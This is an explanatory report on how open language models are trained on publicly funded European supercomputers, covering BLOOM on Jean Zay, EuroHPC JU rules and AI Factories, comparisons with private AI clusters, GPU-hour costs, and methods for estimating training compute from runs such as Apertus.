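# Training large open AI models on public supercomputers: access, oversight and European policy

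## What a public supercomputer is and how it came to train language models

A public supercomputer is a computer built from thousands of linked servers that governments pay for and scientists share. It is usually housed at a national supercomputing centre, which employs the engineers who run it and helps researchers adapt their programs to it. For decades, typical users were climate modellers, physicists and chemists. In the early 2020s, research groups began using these machines to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and releasing the models for anyone to download. The European Union has since made such training an explicit purpose of the supercomputers it helps to buy.

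Often one body owns a public supercomputer and another operates it. In France, a public company, GENCI, owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, operates it with government money. Academic users of such machines normally pay nothing. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, users of the EU's jointly funded machines commit to acknowledge the computing time in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a report when their time ends.

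### Sharing the machine and counting the hours

To run a large program, a user writes a short script that states how many servers it needs and for how long, then submits it as a job. Software called a batch scheduler puts the job in a queue, ranks it against the others, and starts it once enough servers are free. The ranking commonly depends on how long the job has waited, how big it is and how much time its project has already used. While the scheduler gathers servers for a big job, it can fit short ones into the gaps. When the requested time runs out, it stops the program, finished or not, and charges the hours to the project. This works well for many users with modest needs, and Jean Zay had over a thousand research projects in 2022, but it works much less well for a program that needs hundreds of processors for months.

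A project first needs an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time on a named machine for a set period. Centres measure this time in GPU hours or node hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor (the chip that does most AI training) reserved for one hour, while a node hour reserves a whole server, or node. The Jean Zay nodes that trained the model described below held eight GPUs each. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a set of slides from early 2026, lists 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 GPU nodes across the EU's jointly funded supercomputers, an average of just under four per node. The same number of node hours can therefore provide twice as many GPU hours on one machine as on another, even before accounting for differences between the chips.

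Hours measure the machine time a project uses. Researchers measure the work done in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS or flop/s, which measures speed in operations per second. An "exascale" computer can carry out 10^18 operations per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of operations.

### What training produces, and what its makers release

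A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers, usually in two stages.

Pretraining comes first and normally takes most of the computing. The model works through an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these predictions:

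p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that occurred in the text slightly more probable. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions or handles a particular task.

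Developers then decide how much to publish. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but not the text it was trained on. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, documentation, and either its training data or the means to rebuild it. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, are fully open. Outsiders can run, test and adapt either kind, but they need a fully open model to search the training text and see whether the model worked out an answer or the text already contained it. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* described this check as impossible with most models of the time.

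### BLOOM on Jean Zay

That release announced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that is the usual starting point for the history of open models on public machines. Its makers were reacting to a situation they thought unhealthy, in which only rich organisations could afford to train large models, most of those organisations had until recently kept their models private, and most models were trained mainly on English text (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). Outside China, they knew of only one non-corporate group then building large language models, EleutherAI.

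In 2021, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, held talks with GENCI and IDRIS, the two French supercomputing bodies. BigDATAwire (2022) reported that the talks led to a grant of five million CPU hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience, an open collaboration, formed around that grant. More than 1,200 people joined, though only hundreds worked directly on something it released. They split into 30 working groups on topics including data, model design, evaluation, law and ethics. The training text, 1.61 terabytes from 498 datasets, covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

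The final run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). It used 48 nodes of eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, 384 GPUs in all, and the centre kept four more nodes in reserve for failures. Le Scao and colleagues put the consumption at 1,082,990 "compute hours". Dividing by 384 gives 2,820 hours, or 117.5 days, so the unit must be the GPU hour. The run therefore used about 135,000 node hours. CNRS gave a figure of five million hours for the same training. That figure matches the original grant in CPU hours, which CNRS was most likely repeating. Either way, it isn't comparable with the GPU figure.

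The same paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the total FLOP. In the fastest set-up the team tested, each GPU ran at 156 trillion operations per second, half its theoretical peak. If all 384 GPUs had kept up that speed for the whole run, the total would have been about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is best treated as an upper limit, since real runs lose speed to restarts and waiting.

BigScience first experimented with a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 GPUs, using a 16-bit number format that could overflow, and some training runs broke down beyond recovery. The A100s supported a format with a far wider range, which solved the problem. Philippe Lavocat, then head of GENCI, called the extension of Jean Zay at the start of 2022 a crucial factor in the project's success. Public support gave the project new chips when it needed them, as well as funding.

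BLOOM's model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, names as funders the French government, Hugging Face and the organisations that employed the contributors. Hugging Face valued the computing grant at an estimated €3 million. No published total includes the staff time of several hundred researchers, which may well have been worth more than the grant.

In July 2022, CNRS called BLOOM the biggest multilingual model "trained 100% openly and transparently", and Hugging Face said it was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters for almost all of its languages. Both organisations had a stake in the project, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's quality. Le Scao and colleagues were more measured about quality. They claimed competitive results on a wide variety of benchmarks, and stronger results after fine-tuning the model on prompts drawn from 83 datasets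 to produce BLOOMZ.

The claim to openness was easier for outsiders to test. BigScience published the architecture, the code, a catalogue of the data, the training log and, unusually, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The model's licence forbids malicious uses, so its openness was conditional. Sylvie Retailleau, the French research minister, welcomed the model but said that the energy consumption of such models needed thorough assessment before anyone scaled them up. BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest, but European policy has since adopted its arrangement, a public grant of machine time in return for a published model, on a larger scale.

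### EuroHPC JU and the ownership of its machines

In 2018, before BLOOM, the EU set up the body that carries out that policy, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It is based in Luxembourg and pools European and national money to buy supercomputers. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, justified it on grounds of scale, holding that the countries could not reach the same goals separately without duplicating effort. Its present legal basis, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), runs to the end of 2033. The regulation charges the body with building and maintaining a world-leading network of supercomputers, supporting European suppliers and applications, and widening the machines' use among public and private users.

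The members of EuroHPC JU are the EU (represented by the European Commission), the participating states and three private associations. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the number of states at 37, and the European Commission's list includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Serbia and Türkiye. For 2021 to 2027, the Council set the EU's contribution at up to €3.08 billion, provided that the states at least match it.

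EuroHPC JU entrusts each computer to a hosting entity, the national centre that houses and operates it, under an agreement that covers security, data protection, service to users and the accounting of computing hours. Every January the hosting entity must submit an audit report and data on how users used the previous year's computing time. EuroHPC JU owns the most powerful machines outright and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the host country or a group of countries, although in both cases the states pay at least half the cost. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added a class of machine for AI.

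| Class of machine | Owner | EU pays at most | EU's share of computing time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (exascale or faster) | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| AI-optimised (since 2024) | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC JU with the host state or states | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC JU, alone or with private partners | 35% of purchase costs | 35% |

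The last column matters most to users. The EU's share of the computing hours is based on its share of the funding, and the host country or consortium distributes the rest by its own rules. At least two authorities therefore allocate time on each machine, and a team rejected by one may still apply to another if it is eligible.

The 2021 regulation also made the EU's share of computing time free for public-sector users, companies doing research under certain EU programmes, and small firms working on their own innovations. All of these users except the small firms must take an "open science approach" to spreading the knowledge they gain. The Council left the details to EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, and the article does not require teams to release model weights. Commercial users pay market prices and may use no more than a fifth of the EU's time on any machine.

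In EuroHPC JU's first years, PRACE, an older European partnership, ran the scientific review of applications for it. EuroHPC JU took over that work at the end of 2022 and now offers several ongoing ways to apply for computing time.

### The 2024 amendment and the AI Factories

None of the objectives the Council set in 2021 concerned training AI models. On 13 September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to start-ups developing "trustworthy" AI. The Commission proposed the necessary legal change in January 2024, the Council adopted it on 17 June, and it took effect on 9 July (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The stated reason was that the existing law did not allow EuroHPC JU to offer computing power and services tailored to large-scale AI training.

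The amendment created the AI Factory, which the Council defines as an entity that combines a supercomputer suited to AI, or an AI section of one, with a data centre, dedicated access, support services and people who know how to use them. Engineers there are supposed to help start-ups that have never worked on a shared scientific machine adapt their code, and the hosting entity of an AI-optimised machine must set up a single point of contact for such users. An existing centre can become an AI Factory if it shows that its machine has enough capacity to train large general-purpose models.

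The Council's amendment also requires AI-optimised computers, and older ones upgraded for AI, to be used primarily for developing and testing large AI models and applications, with dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with the Union's values qualify for access. The amendment sets no criteria for those terms, so the people reviewing applications have considerable discretion.

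By March 2026 EuroHPC JU had selected 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", national offices that give their users remote access to a factory's computer elsewhere. Construction was well behind selection. According to slides from early 2026, three factories relied on computers that were still in procurement, under installation or about to enter production, six were giving users access to existing machines until new ones arrived, and ten were waiting for systems that had not yet been installed. In the same year a further amendment, published on EUR-Lex, extended EuroHPC JU's remit to AI gigafactories, planned data centres several times larger.

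### The team and the official

These arrangements bring together two groups with different problems. The first is a team at a university, public institute or small company that wants to train an open model. It has to work out how many GPU hours the run will take, find an authority willing to grant them, and keep a program running for weeks on a machine whose queue serves many other projects. It also has to comply with data and AI law, and then evaluate the model.

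The other is the official, in a ministry, a supercomputing centre or EuroHPC JU, who must decide how to allocate public computing time. By early 2026 EuroHPC JU had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. A run the size of BLOOM's would take about 270,000 node hours on nodes with four GPUs, more than four times that average. The comparison understates the run's relative demand, because the average includes nodes without GPUs. The official has to judge whether a published model, and the people who learned to build it, are worth the climate simulations or drug studies that the same hours could have supported.

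## How public supercomputers differ from privately owned AI clusters

Officials choosing between language models and climate simulations have only a handful of suitable machines to allocate. The table lists the main ones in and around Europe as of late 2026. Most use Nvidia chips. AI computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The GH200 combines a GPU of that generation with an ordinary processor in one module, while the A100 and AMD's MI250X are a generation older.

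| Machine | AI chips | Number | Power (MW) | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | 15.8 | September 2025 |
| Leonardo, Italy | Nvidia A100 (custom version) | 13,824 | 7.5 | November 2022 |
| LUMI, Finland | AMD MI250X | about 11,900 | 7.1 | June 2022 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Nvidia GH200 | 10,752 | 7.1 | 2024 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | Nvidia GH200 | 5,448 | 3.6* | July 2025 |
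| MareNostrum 5, Spain | Nvidia H100 | 4,480 | 3.6* | December 2023 |
| Daedalus, Greece | Nvidia GH200 | about 2,000* | 1.4* | October 2026 |
| Arrhenius, Sweden | Nvidia GH200 | 1,528 | 1.1* | September 2026 |
| Jean Zay, France | Nvidia H100, plus older chips | 1,456 H100s | 1.2* (H100s only) | 2019; H100s added by 2025 |

The power figures without an asterisk were measured during a benchmark and come from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Those for JUPITER and Alps are from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), and those for LUMI and Leonardo are from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Figures with an asterisk are estimates. For MareNostrum 5, Daedalus and Arrhenius, the estimate is the machine's speed divided by its efficiency, both from EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026). For Isambard-AI and Jean Zay, it is the number of chips multiplied by the power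 per chip of a similar machine.

EuroHPC JU inaugurated Daedalus on 19 October, and the machine serves the Greek AI Factory, Pharos (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Arrhenius opened six weeks earlier at Linköping, where a Swedish AI Factory, MIMER, is to get a separate machine. Leonardo has gained an upgrade called LISA, but the table does not include its chips.

The largest new machines have not yet been delivered. Alice Recoque, the second European exascale system, will use AMD's MI430X chips. The French state-owned company Bull is due to deliver it in stages from the end of 2026, at a cost of €554 million, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (2026). Finland's LUMI-AI will use the same chips, and EuroHPC JU has promised that it will have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects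 Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Luxembourg plans a smaller system, MeluXina-AI, with just over 2,100 accelerators.

### The largest private clusters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, estimates the size of private sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as updated on 6 November, lists the New Carlisle site shared by Amazon and Anthropic as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of power for computing hardware. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is second with about 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824 MW. Colossus 2 led the ranking in September.

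The ranking of the largest sites is uncertain. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In a report on a Huawei data centre, also dated 6 November, it still called Colossus 2 the largest in the world, but by computing capacity. Ranking by computing capacity can give a different order from ranking by power, because sites with similar power can hold quite different chips.

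Such errors could not close the gap with the public machines. New Carlisle's power capacity is about 66 times JUPITER's power draw, and the nine machines in the table together draw roughly 48 MW, less than a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. The comparison slightly overstates the private site's advantage, because Epoch AI estimates the most a site can draw, while TOP500 records what a machine drew during one test. A private data centre may also run many jobs at once or serve a chatbot's users, so its whole capacity is seldom available to one training run.

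Chip counts show a similar difference. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* put the three-building Colossus complex at roughly 770,000 GPUs in September 2026. The nine public machines have about 75,000 in total.

### How ownership moved from governments to companies

The gap between public and private systems is recent. In 2019 the fastest systems for AI were government science machines such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks the change since then, using public information on 501 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and on 225 older ones. The information came from company announcements, TOP500 entries and web searches. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training and reach at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. Speed was calculated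 by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed the chip maker advertises, so the figures are theoretical maximums.

By this measure, companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The speed of the fastest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the fastest public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew by roughly 40% a year. The paper attributes this to investment. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 brought in money for larger clusters, which produced better models and more money, while government budgets for supercomputers rose slowly.

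The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Its 15% figure for the public share is probably too high, because governments publish details of their machines and companies often don't. If the dataset includes every public system and all the missing capacity is private, the public share would be only 1.5–3%. The true figure is likely to lie between that and 15%.

Ownership of a supercomputer is an imperfect guide to who can train a model on it. A university can rent a company's chips, and El Capitan, the largest public system in the dataset, belongs to a US nuclear weapons laboratory that does not offer it to outside model builders. For Europe, the location of the machines is more useful to know. Pilz and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, machines in the EU had computing power equivalent to 50,000 H100s, compared with 850,000 in the United States.

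JUPITER opened after the study ended and added about 24,000 H100-class chips, nearly half of the earlier EU total. Private sites grew faster. The largest had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and according to Epoch AI the record has since doubled every seven months. If that pace held until November 2026, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and JUPITER would be 2% of its size. Total European investment in supercomputers and AI Factories is around €10 billion for 2021–2027, according to EuroHPC JU slides hosted by the EU's space agency (EUSPA, 2026). Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware in xAI's first Colossus cluster alone cost $7 billion.

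### Sharing a scientific machine

A model builder who moves from a rented cluster to a public one will also have to queue with other users. LUMI has supported more than 4,600 projects in 40 scientific subfields over four years (LUMI, 2026). On JUPITER, neuroscientists trained CytoNet, a model of the brain's microscopic structure, on 4,096 chips in under five days, and another team simulated the Earth's climate system at a resolution of one kilometre on 20,480 chips. Both examples come from NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, a supplier's choice of success stories, but they illustrate the scheduling problem. The climate run needed about 85% of the machine, so it could not have started while a language model was training on a third of the chips.

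Training a large language model occupies chips for much longer than most scientific programs do. The best-documented case in Europe is Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, put the main run at over six million GPU hours in roughly three months. That is about a quarter of what the Alps supercomputer's GH200 chips could have delivered in that time.

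The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre divides the servers of its Alps supercomputer among separate platforms for weather and climate, general science and machine learning. Staff temporarily moved servers to the machine-learning platform so that the team training the model could meet its release date, and they also extended the usual time limits on jobs. The team still had to split the training run into a chain of jobs, each of which saved its state shortly before its time ran out, and other users' programs sometimes slowed the training by overloading the shared storage. Coles and colleagues contrast this with the large cloud companies, which run uniform clusters for a single purpose.

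Like public centres, companies divide their clusters between different uses, in their case experiments, training and paying customers. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest final training runs required. A company with that much spare capacity can let a run continue for months without stopping its other work. A company also has one management to settle conflicts over chips, whereas a public centre answers to several funders and thousands of users.

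### Replacement, suppliers and staff

Public supercomputers also stay in use as their chips become outdated. LUMI and Leonardo both opened in 2022, with chips designed a year or two earlier, and they still ranked 11th and 13th in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU. Turnover has slowed across the whole ranking, and TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems in that edition, the fewest it has recorded. A team on an older machine needs more GPU hours for the same work, and new training software may support the older chips poorly. Jean Zay has partly avoided these problems by adding new chips in stages.

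Replacing a public supercomputer takes time. The consortium behind LUMI-AI formed in April 2025, EuroHPC JU awarded the contract in 2026, and the machine is still under construction. By contrast, SpaceXAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine. Part of the difference is manufacturing capacity. Bull, which has won 15 of EuroHPC JU's 18 tenders, assembles its machines at one plant in Angers. The plant recently doubled its output to 12 racks a month, but the 94 racks for Alice Recoque alone still take almost eight months to produce. Bull says it could not have built Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI at the same time before the expansion.

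TOP500 rank can mislead anyone choosing a machine for AI. The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations, while AI training uses much less precise numbers. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, has no GPUs and ranks only fourth on a companion benchmark that uses mixed precision.

Staff may be harder to replace than chips. Public centres generally pay university or civil-service salaries, well below what AI companies offer the same engineers, yet users of a shared machine depend on the centre's engineers more than cloud customers depend on their provider's. For Apertus, engineers at the Swiss centre rewrote a mathematical function that had stopped the training program from running, and made it about 20% faster. With help from industry partners, they also traced a network slowdown at large scale to a fault in a communication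 library. Three employees of HPE, which built the machine, and one from Nvidia co-wrote the Apertus paper. How much the AI Factories can help start-ups will depend on whether the centres keep such engineers.

### Who decides, and what the user owes

A company that can afford to rent a private cluster can train any model the provider's terms allow, and it does not have to report the results to the public. EuroHPC JU's users accept reporting and open-science duties in return for free computing time. Companies that want to keep their results private can ask the hosting centre for its pay-per-use conditions.

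Some companies already train AI models on public supercomputers. The Standard reported that OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and Domyn, a firm backed by the European Commission, are trying to train frontier-class models on JUPITER. Bull declined to name the other companies doing so. Suppliers commonly keep their customers' names private, but this is harder to defend when taxpayers bought the machine.

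Users of public supercomputers also have to apply by set deadlines and wait for review. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, applicants for small test allocations hear back within two weeks of a monthly deadline, and the review for AI projects in science takes about a month. Scientists who want a large share of a machine can apply only twice a year, and the review takes four months, or six for the very largest requests. If they miss a deadline, they may therefore wait most of a year to start a run. A separate group, the AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group, selects the companies that get access.

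Private owners can refuse access faster than operators of public supercomputers and don't have to give reasons. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as its user, so even a leading AI company may depend on a rival's willingness to rent out its chips.

### What a free GPU hour costs

Researchers usually pay nothing for an allocation, but somebody does. The cost of one GPU hour can be estimated as

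cost per GPU hour = (P/L + M) / (N × 8,760 × u) + k × e

Here P is the purchase price of the machine, L is its working life in years, M is the yearly cost of staff, maintenance and the building, and N is the number of GPUs. The fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that users get is u. The last term is the cost of electricity, where k is the power per GPU in kilowatts, including cooling, and e is the price per kilowatt-hour.

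In early 2026, EuroHPC JU published purchase budgets of €510 million for its first generation of machines, which have 30,324 GPUs, and €567.8 million for its exascale programme. JUPITER is one of two exascale machines, so its price was at most the second figure and probably well below it. EuroHPC JU published no running costs, so the estimates below assume a life of five years, 85% use, electricity at 0.20 per kilowatt-hour (in euros or dollars), 10% more electricity for cooling, and other running costs of 10% of the purchase price each year. The last row applies the same method to Colossus as Pilz and colleagues described it in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 MW of power, cooling included.

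| Cost per GPU hour | Purchase | Staff, upkeep, building | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First EuroHPC machines (mostly A100 and MI250X) | €0.45 | €0.23 | €0.12 | €0.80 |
| JUPITER, at the ceiling price (GH200) | €0.64 | €0.32 | €0.14 | €1.10 |
| Colossus, March 2025 (H100 and H200) | $0.94 | $0.47 | $0.30 | $1.71 |

The figure in the first row is also on the high side, because it includes the cost of thousands of ordinary processor nodes bought from the same budget as the GPUs. JUPITER's figure would rise to €1.50 with a four-year life and 70% use, or fall to about €0.95 with six years and 90% use. The Colossus figure is the least certain of the three. Pilz and colleagues estimate that 90% of their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true value, and they note that public buyers often get larger discounts. None of the totals includes a return for investors.

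Cloud companies commonly charged $2–4 an hour for an H100-class chip in 2025, with long reservations at the lower end. Prices have moved with demand since then, so a team's own 2026 quote is a better comparison with the table. On these figures, a public GPU hour is cheaper unless that quote is about €1.10 or less. The saving comes mostly from not paying the cloud company's profit, since public centres have no obvious technical advantage in running the chips.

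At €1.10 an hour, the main Apertus run would have cost between €6 million and €7 million. The actual cost to the public depends on demand for the machine. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the run cost little more than its electricity, under €1 million. If other projects were waiting, as they usually are on a popular machine, those projects lost the full value of the hours.

Applicants also have to wait for a review. A team of ten people who each cost €80,000 a year costs €400,000 over a six-month review, enough to buy about 360,000 GPU hours at JUPITER's estimated cost. A well-organised team loses less because it can use some of that time to prepare data and test code. A start-up that needs a model within the quarter may still find the cloud cheaper.

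## Estimating how much computing time a training run needs

A team needs to estimate its GPU hours before it can apply for an allocation or assess a cloud company's quote, and the official reviewing the application needs the same estimate to judge whether the request is reasonable. The estimate is the number of FLOP the training will take divided by the speed each GPU will reach in practice. Published figures from runs on public machines can be used to check the result, and they suggest requesting considerably more than the formula gives.

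### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. When the model reads a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The total is therefore

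FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the model reads the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

The factor of 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts it between 5 and 8 in most cases and uses 6 as a baseline. The rule ignores operations that involve no parameters, chiefly attention, in which the model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. Attention takes little computation when the stretches are short, but the computation per token grows with their length. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on the successor to the Swiss Apertus models, gives speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model that imply a factor of about 6.5 for stretches of 8,192 tokens, 8 for 32,000 tokens and 20 for 262,000. Developers usually train on very long texts only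 briefly at the end, so the rule of 6 is still adequate for most of a run.

### From FLOP to GPU hours

The conversion to machine time is

GPU hours = FLOP / (3,600 × S)

where S is the number of operations each GPU carries out per second, averaged over the run. Chip makers advertise a peak speed, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists as 312 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) for Nvidia's A100, 989 for the H100 and 2,250 for the newer B200. These peaks apply to the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real runs fall far below them, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

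The handbook advises aiming for more than 40% of the peak. Meta reached 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller open European model, lists training stages that total 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and about 240,000 GPU hours, nearly all on A100s. That is about 66 TFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of the peak. The table shows how such differences change the computing time a run needs. Its figure for Apertus comes from the calculation in the next part.

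| Model | Chip | Share of peak speed | GPU hours per 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | A100 | 21% | 4.2 million |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | 30% | 0.95 million |
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% | 0.65–0.74 million |

An A100 hour in EngGPT2's training did less than a quarter of the work of a GH200 hour in Apertus's training. A request for "two million GPU hours" therefore means little unless the applicant names the chip.

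### The Apertus 70B run

Apertus 70B is a good test of the method because its makers published nearly every figure. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus*, gives 15 trillion pretraining tokens, so

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 6.74 × 10^24 operations, calculated with a short program that counts each type of operation, including attention. The 7% difference is too small to matter for planning.

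The main run used about 6 million GPU hours. Dividing 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 290 TFLOP/s per chip, or 30% of the GH200's advertised peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The team also directly measured 723 tokens per second per GPU with 4,096 GPUs working together. Each token takes about 420 billion operations, which gives 304 TFLOP/s, close to the first result. The 30% figure slightly understates how efficiently the engineers used the chips, because the Swiss centre limits each GH200 to 660 watts, and Xu and colleagues note that the chip cannot reach its advertised peak under that limit.

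The two speeds agree so well because the figure of 6 million GPU hours includes almost no interruptions. At 723 tokens per second, the model would have needed 5.8 million GPU hours without stops. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 6 million figure an underestimate, since it omits the time spent loading the model, recovering from failures, waiting during downtime and running slowly at the start. They estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU hours, with each GPU averaging about 200 TFLOP/s, 20% of its peak. A team that had requested only 6 million hours would have run out about two-thirds of the way through.

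The next campaign on the same machine was slower still. For Apertus 1.5, the team continued training the 70B model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which took 1.5 million GPU hours according to the logs. That is about 750,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, compared with 590,000 in the 90-day estimate. At the newer rate, the original 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 11 million GPU hours. Scheduling limits and failures split the work into 101 stretches. Starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures cut the effective speed by roughly 30%.

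The number of chips also affects the total GPU hours. In a scaling test, the Apertus team kept the amount of text per training step fixed and increased the number of GPUs from 32, the fewest with enough memory, to 4,096. At the largest size, each GPU did 80% of the ideal amount of work because the chips spent more time exchanging results, so the same training took about 25% more GPU hours. Teams accept the extra GPU hours because training on fewer chips would take far too long. On 32 GPUs, the run would have lasted more than 16 years.

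For a first estimate on GH200 or H100 chips at a public centre, it is therefore safer to assume 200 TFLOP/s per chip than 290. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, takes 9.5 million GPU hours at 290 TFLOP/s and 14 million at 200.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. N in the formula is then the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula this way.

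The total number of parameters can be very misleading for such models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the compute of Apertus 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters.

A small model can also need a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. *ÜberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B, a small dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is more than a quarter of the compute used for Apertus 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters.

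Mixtures of experts do not save memory in the same way, because all the parameters must stay loaded during training. The model therefore still needs many chips, and sending tokens to the right experts adds traffic between them. A team planning its first such run would be wise to assume it will reach a lower share of peak speed than Apertus did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful pretraining run. A project also needs computing time for earlier experiments, failed attempts, data preparation and later stages of training.

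Experiments are probably the largest omission from an estimate that covers only the final training run. Xu and colleagues logged roughly 2 million GPU hours of production pretraining for the two Apertus 1.5 models, while the allocation for the whole project was 9 million, excluding idle time and hours used by related projects. The difference includes tests of different recipes, evaluation and post-training (which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant). Apertus 1.5 as a whole therefore took about 4.5 times as many hours as its production pretraining.

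Failed attempts can use little computing time if the team notices them early. While training the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters, the team tried switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which made training 26% faster. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's error rose noticeably, and the team went back to the old format. At the measured speed, the lost work amounted to about 9,500 GPU hours. A mistake that surfaced only after several trillion tokens would have wasted far more, particularly on the 70B model.

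Data preparation takes little computing time unless a team uses another AI model to filter the text. According to Coles and colleagues, converting the whole Apertus dataset into tokens took about 60 node hours with the best settings, or 240 GPU hours on Alps, not counting the tests that found those settings. The conversion put so much load on the shared storage that other users temporarily had trouble reaching their files.

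Computing time is hardest to estimate for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The formula counts the tokens the model learns from but omits the work of writing them. Writing is inefficient because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that an A100's memory speed would limit a 70-billion-parameter model to about 14 tokens per second if it handled one request at a time. That would use less than 1% of the chip's peak speed. Handling many requests together is much more efficient, but post-training is still slow compared with pretraining.

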